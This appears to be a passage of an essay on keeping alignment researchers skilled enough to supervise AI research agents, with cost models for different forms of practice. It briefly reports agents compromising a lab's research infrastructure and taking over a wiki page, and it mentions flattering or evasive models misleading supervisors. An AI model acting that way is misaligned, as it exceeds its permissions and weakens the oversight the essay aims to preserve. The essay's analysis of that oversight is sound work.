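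A laboratory could try each new case on an agent first. Cases that the agent solves easily would suit newcomers working without AI, who need to learn what a flattering or evasive model sounds like. Experienced staff could use agents on the harder cases, and the organisers could compare their results with those of the agent alone. If the agent alone finds the flaw in 8 of 20 cases and staff working with it find 15, the staff are adding a lot. If they find only 9, they are adding little or nothing, and the organisers should check whether they ignored good clues or accepted the agent's first explanation.

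## What practice costs and what it buys

No lab could run all of these regimes at full length and still do much research. They exercise different skills and fail in different ways.

| Regime | Skill exercised | Researcher time | Feedback | Evidence | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved problems | Every step, or the stage that the team reserves | Hours for a stage, weeks for a whole problem | Slow, unless agents solve the same problem in parallel | Existing practice in a few university groups | People break the rule near deadlines, or get only trivial problems |
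| Rebuilding AI results | Design, coding, debugging, interpretation | Days for one result, over a week for a paper | When she compares her code with the agent's | Experiments on how well people check papers | Covers very few results |
| Comprehension audits | Reading code; defending a design | Ninety minutes plus preparation | At the meeting or soon after | Proposal only | One colleague answers for the whole team |
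| Rotation | Whatever the host team still does by hand | A day a week, or three to six months at a time | As fast as the experiments | Existing practice elsewhere; weak support from surgery | The host team leaves its experiments to agents |
| Recurrent exercises | Finding staged faults in code and data | About half a day each quarter | The same afternoon | Compulsory for pilots and reactor operators; refreshers slowed decay in other tasks | People learn the familiar faults |
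| Blind auditing games | Guessing what is wrong with a model and testing the guess | An afternoon, or up to 48 hours a model | The same day in a short game | Research teams have played them to test methods | Fresh, realistic flaws run out |

Nobody has measured how any of these regimes affects alignment researchers' skill.

Exercises and games take a few hours and give quick feedback, but they mostly provide practice in finding faults. Reserved problems and rebuilding results take longer but use more skills. Suppose a researcher works 230 days a year and spends a tenth of them, 23 days, on practice. She could spend two days on four half-day exercises, two on four short auditing games, seven on rebuilding one result and twelve on a small problem without AI. A six-month rotation would use five years' worth of practice days at once, although she would still produce research during it.

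### What a tenth of researchers' time costs

If 50 alignment researchers spend 10 per cent of their time on practice that produces nothing else of value, the team gives up the time of five full-time researchers. How much research it loses depends on what limits its output.

At OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, 50 researchers use 155 agent-workdays every working day. If each person can direct and check no more than 3.1, 45 people can direct only 139.5, so the team loses 10 per cent of its agents' work along with 10 per cent of its people's. Over a year of 230 working days, the loss is 1,150 researcher-days and 3,565 agent-workdays.

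Now suppose the team has enough computing power for only 130 agent-workdays a day. Forty-five people can direct all of that work, so the agents do as much as before. The team loses only what the other five would have added by choosing better experiments or noticing more mistakes.

Most teams probably fall somewhere in between. A simple formula covers the range:

share of output lost = 1 − 0.9^a

Here 0.9 is the share of human time that remains, and *a* measures how strongly output depends on human time. The team loses 10 per cent of its output if *a* is 1, about 5 per cent if *a* is 0.5, and about 2 per cent if *a* is 0.2.

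If, as Africa thinks, alignment research mainly lacks good judgement about questions, it would sit near the expensive end. *Atria Dawn* (2026), in which developers describe how they built an AI model, gives this view some support. They analysed 769 task records from 56 participants and concluded that people were concentrating their effort on deciding what to pursue and how the evidence should guide the work.

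Computing power seems to be scarce too, at least at OpenAI. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model, and within a week the number of processors assigned to training experiments on models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent. OpenAI reports that increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so its researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the processors. But these figures don't cover alignment research separately, and some of the experiments may have been poor.

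*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace scarce computing power with research labour. One version of the estimate suggested that they can do so easily, but another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments at the leading companies, suggested that they can hardly do so at all. If the second is right, a lab short of computing power would lose little by letting its researchers practise. The data were limited, and the two results are too far apart to establish how much a lab would lose.

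The amount of research lost to an hour of practice could also change as agents improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a mix of tasks that only people can do and tasks that AI can do, where plenty of one kind cannot easily make up for too little of the other. In a model like this, if agents only become cheaper to run, the human tasks limit overall progress, and an hour of practice sets research back more. If agents learn to do more of the human tasks, an hour of practice may set research back less.

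Ten per cent is probably too high an estimate of the work lost to practice, even where the need for human direction limits how much gets done, because rebuilding a result can expose a real error and agents can keep running while a researcher practises. Some agents would get stuck without her, though, because people still have to step in during many of the longer tasks.

### When practice pays for itself

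Practice is worth its cost when

added chance of catching a serious error × loss averted > value of the research forgone

Suppose that once a year the team is about to adopt a bad method that would waste three months' work, or 25 per cent of its annual output. If practice reduces annual output by 10 per cent, it has to raise the chance of catching the error by 40 percentage points to break even (0.10 / 0.25). That seems far too much to expect, given how little training helped medical reviewers. If computing power is the main limit and practice reduces output by only 2 per cent, 8 points would be enough.

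The team might also approve a model that goes on to do enormous harm. Practice might help them catch such a model, but the alignment research they gave up in order to practise might also have prevented the disaster, so the comparison should include the value of that research. The size of the possible loss isn't enough to justify the practice, because a large enough loss would justify almost any measure that made the disaster even slightly less likely.

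Suppose that a full year of the team's research lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point. If practice displaces 10 per cent of that research, the team gives up 0.1 points of that reduction. Suppose also that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a disastrous error that no other safeguard would stop reaches these reviewers. If practice makes them 5 percentage points more likely to catch it, the chance of a disaster falls by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 points, which equals the loss. The size of the disaster doesn't change this comparison because it affects both sides equally.

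The table varies only the improvement in the reviewers' chance of catching the error.

| Improvement | Reduction in the chance of disaster | If practice costs 10% of output | If practice costs 2% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.02 points | Not worth it | Breaks even |
| 5 points | 0.10 points | Breaks even | Worth it |
| 10 points | 0.20 points | Worth it | Worth it |

All these inputs are invented, and the 2 per cent chance matters as much as the improvement does. A laboratory can measure how much practice improves checking, but it can hardly measure the chance of a rare disaster. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, an essay by an independent researcher, describes a plan to secretly give AI safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, and see whether they notice. The independent researcher now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though something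 similar might. A laboratory could replace the invented figure for improvement with a measured one by giving such a test to people who had practised and people who had not.

The laboratory should also consider spending the practice time on checking agents' work instead. Five people who only read agents' code and transcripts might catch more errors than 50 people whom practice had made slightly better at checking.

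Over several years, lost skill can also cancel out AI's productivity gains. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models workers whose AI tools never fail and make them more productive at any given skill level. But the workers put in less effort, so they learn less, and the loss of skill can eventually outweigh the initial gain, leaving average output lower than it would have been with less AI help.

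### Whether people will still need the skills

One engineer told Anthropic's interviewers that their skills were fading but "could come back if they ever needed to". Experiments on relearning partly support this, since people usually regain a skill faster than they first learned it.

Researchers who return to unaided work still need time and someone to learn from. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models lost skill as a penalty for stopping AI use that grows the longer a person has used it. Two people may use AI in the same way today when only one of them could go back to working without it, and their managers would see no difference until they tried. Help may also be harder to find. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, that attendance fell in 2026, and that one team has stopped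 holding them. The company presents this as a sign that agents solve such problems well, which may be true, but a researcher who wanted to relearn debugging would have fewer colleagues to ask.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a cycle in which people who rely on AI lose skill, which makes them rely on it more. Some continued practice weakens this cycle, and with enough practice, a group's past use of AI no longer determines where the group ends up. The model assumes that people can always recover their skill by working unaided, though the paper acknowledges that relearning may become harder after long disuse in some fields. This model and the previous one show what follows from their assumptions, and neither measures how quickly anyone regains research skills.

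Another Anthropic engineer rejected the idea of getting rusty, because it assumes that coding will go back to how it was before Claude 3.5. Programming has changed in this way before, when most programmers stopped managing a computer's memory by hand and left it to the programming language. One engineer was glad to have learned such low-level work but would rather think about what the code makes possible. On this view, practising without AI in 2026 means practising an obsolete way of working.

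The comparison works best for tools that do the same thing every time. Unlike a programming language that manages memory, a research agent may decide what counts as deception and which results to leave out of a report. A security engineer told Anthropic about a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a very talented junior engineer. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Hands-on research could therefore still be useful as training for people who check agents' work, even if it disappears as a job.

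A more hopeful argument is that AI will make checking easier. Carlsmith wants automated researchers to do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI. If they succeed, someone with modest skills and good tools might outperform today's experts. Mitchell and colleagues agree that people need better tools but doubt that tools are enough. Relying on AI may weaken the abilities a person needs to judge its explanations, and seeing an explanation first can bias her judgement. They recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, but don't estimate the cost. The experiment in which AI-assisted teams found fewer serious errors than unaided teams supports their doubt, though it used models from 2024 or earlier.

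Carlsmith also gives the best reason to worry about time. He calls humans "slow, and scarce" and fears that if AI speeds up capabilities work while safety work still depends on people, there won't be enough time to make the systems safe. He would like AI systems to do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, while people evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. The argument is harsher for someone thinking of entering the field, because training for a job makes little sense if AI will be doing it before the training ends.

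But Carlsmith's arrangement still relies on people who can recognise a problem. The delay from practice is also limited, since in the worst case described above the 50 researchers would need just over 13 months to do 12 months' work. That delay could matter a great deal if a competitor were about to release a dangerous model, but very little if computing power were the real limit. Carlsmith also stresses the importance of slowing capabilities work, which would give people more time for both research and practice.

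### When a laboratory stops trusting its agents

A laboratory may have to stop relying on an AI system at short notice. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training models after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted Astra after finding signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that evidence then emerged of an incident OpenAI had not disclosed, in which another group of its agents took over a German wiki page. A researcher who needed two months to get back into practice would have been little help in any of these cases.

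However, OpenAI's researchers don't seem to have gone back to working by hand when the company tightened security around Astra. They moved much of Astra's computing power to other models. Unaided skill matters most when a laboratory doubts all the models it might use instead, for example because it trained them in the same way and suspects that they share a hidden flaw. The laboratory then has as much reason to doubt an AI's help in checking a result as to doubt the result itself.

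Even then, people could redo only part of the work. Participants in *Atria Dawn* estimated that about a third of the tasks they had completed with AI would have been infeasible without it. This self-reported figure suggests that people working without AI should check the few results on which an important decision depends, rather than try to replace the agents. A laboratory could prepare for this without training everyone. If 10 of its 50 researchers spent a fifth of their time on practice, that would take up 4 per cent of the researchers' total time.

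The other supervisors still have to judge agents' work every day, and their mistakes can affect more than one project. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a company that trains its next model on a tired supervisor's approvals will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, making the next supervisor's job harder. Companies increasingly use AI systems instead of people to rate outputs, which would weaken this effect but also remove a human check.

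Newcomers need practice for a different reason, because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models how much a worker learns on the job from an AI tool that sometimes fails. If the tool never works, she has no good output to learn from, and if it never fails, she never has to do the task herself. The model therefore makes learning proportional to

p(1 − p)

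where p is the chance that the tool works. At 90 per cent reliability this comes to 0.09, and at 99 per cent to about 0.01. Learning on the job falls by a factor of nine, while failures become ten times rarer. So better agents reduce both the need for a newcomer's skill and her chances to acquire it. Whether to give her extra practice depends on how bad the remaining failures are. The formula is a simplifying assumption, and nobody has fitted it to researchers.

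### Building AI that does research with people

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), by two researchers at Meta, proposes an option between letting agents take over research and setting time aside to work without them. It recommends building AI systems specifically to do research with people, and contrasts this "co-improvement" with the more common goal of an AI that improves itself without human help. People and AI would jointly choose problems, design and run experiments, and study the errors.

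Weston and Foerster want new tests of how well an AI collaborates on research, and then training that improves its scores, as companies have done for coding. They expect collaboration to be faster than full automation because people and AI are good at different things, and safer because people can steer the work at every step. They also want people to become better researchers along the way.

If this worked, daily research would double as practice, and the 10 per cent in the example could fall to almost nothing. But their position paper doesn't measure anyone's skill, and the Turkish students whose AI tutor gave hints learned only about as much as students without AI. Weston and Foerster also propose having AI analyse individual successes and failures at scale, although reading such cases is one of the skills a supervisor most needs to keep. And they expect AI to overtake people in more and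 more areas, which would leave the human partner with less and less to do.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) takes up their idea with a training method called AutoInteract. Agents practise on tasks in which simulated users explain what they meant, give feedback and change their requirements over several turns. This improved the agents' performance on algorithm and software problems, but an agent that understands requests better might leave its user with even less to work out. To find out whether co-improvement helps people too, a laboratory would have to test the human partners without AI every few months. It could also design the agent to withhold its hypothesis until the researcher had written down hers.

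### Who could lose skill before March 2028

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of a research intern. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If research skills faded at the average rate in Tatel and Ackerman's experiments, someone who gave up hands-on work in September 2026 would lose half of her gains in accuracy by about March 2027, a year before the target date. Skill decay could therefore matter before the automated researcher arrives, even if OpenAI meets its target.

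Practice would probably matter least for someone with ten years of experience running experiments, who might need only a few short exercises a year. Someone who had spent only a year or two on experiments before agents took over that work has more reason to worry about losing her skills. A recruit who starts in autumn 2026 has no research skill to lose, but by March 2028 she could have spent 18 months directing agents without ever having found a bug herself.

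Her lack of skill won't matter if AI systems can by then do alignment research without supervision. But OpenAI describes its goal as a system that works under human supervision, so people who can judge research would still be needed if it met that goal. *When do alignment researchers retire?* (Taylor, 2024) asked when people would stop being useful. The commenter Seth Herd replied that their work would matter most while AI was better than people at some kinds of thinking and worse at others. He expected people to keep doing technical alignment research for a few years after AI reached roughly human level. This is one person's guess, but if he is right, today's recruits may be supervising agents when their work matters most.

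A laboratory could lose less output by giving junior staff most of the practice. Suppose the team of 50 has 20 senior and 30 junior researchers, and an hour of a senior researcher's time adds three times as much to the team's output as an hour of a junior's. If everyone spends 10 per cent of their time on practice, the team loses up to 10 per cent of its output. If the juniors spend 15 per cent and the seniors 2.5 per cent, the total hours are the same but the maximum loss falls to about 6.7 per cent. Someone senior would still have to set the juniors' exercises and review the results with them, which would offset part of this reduction.
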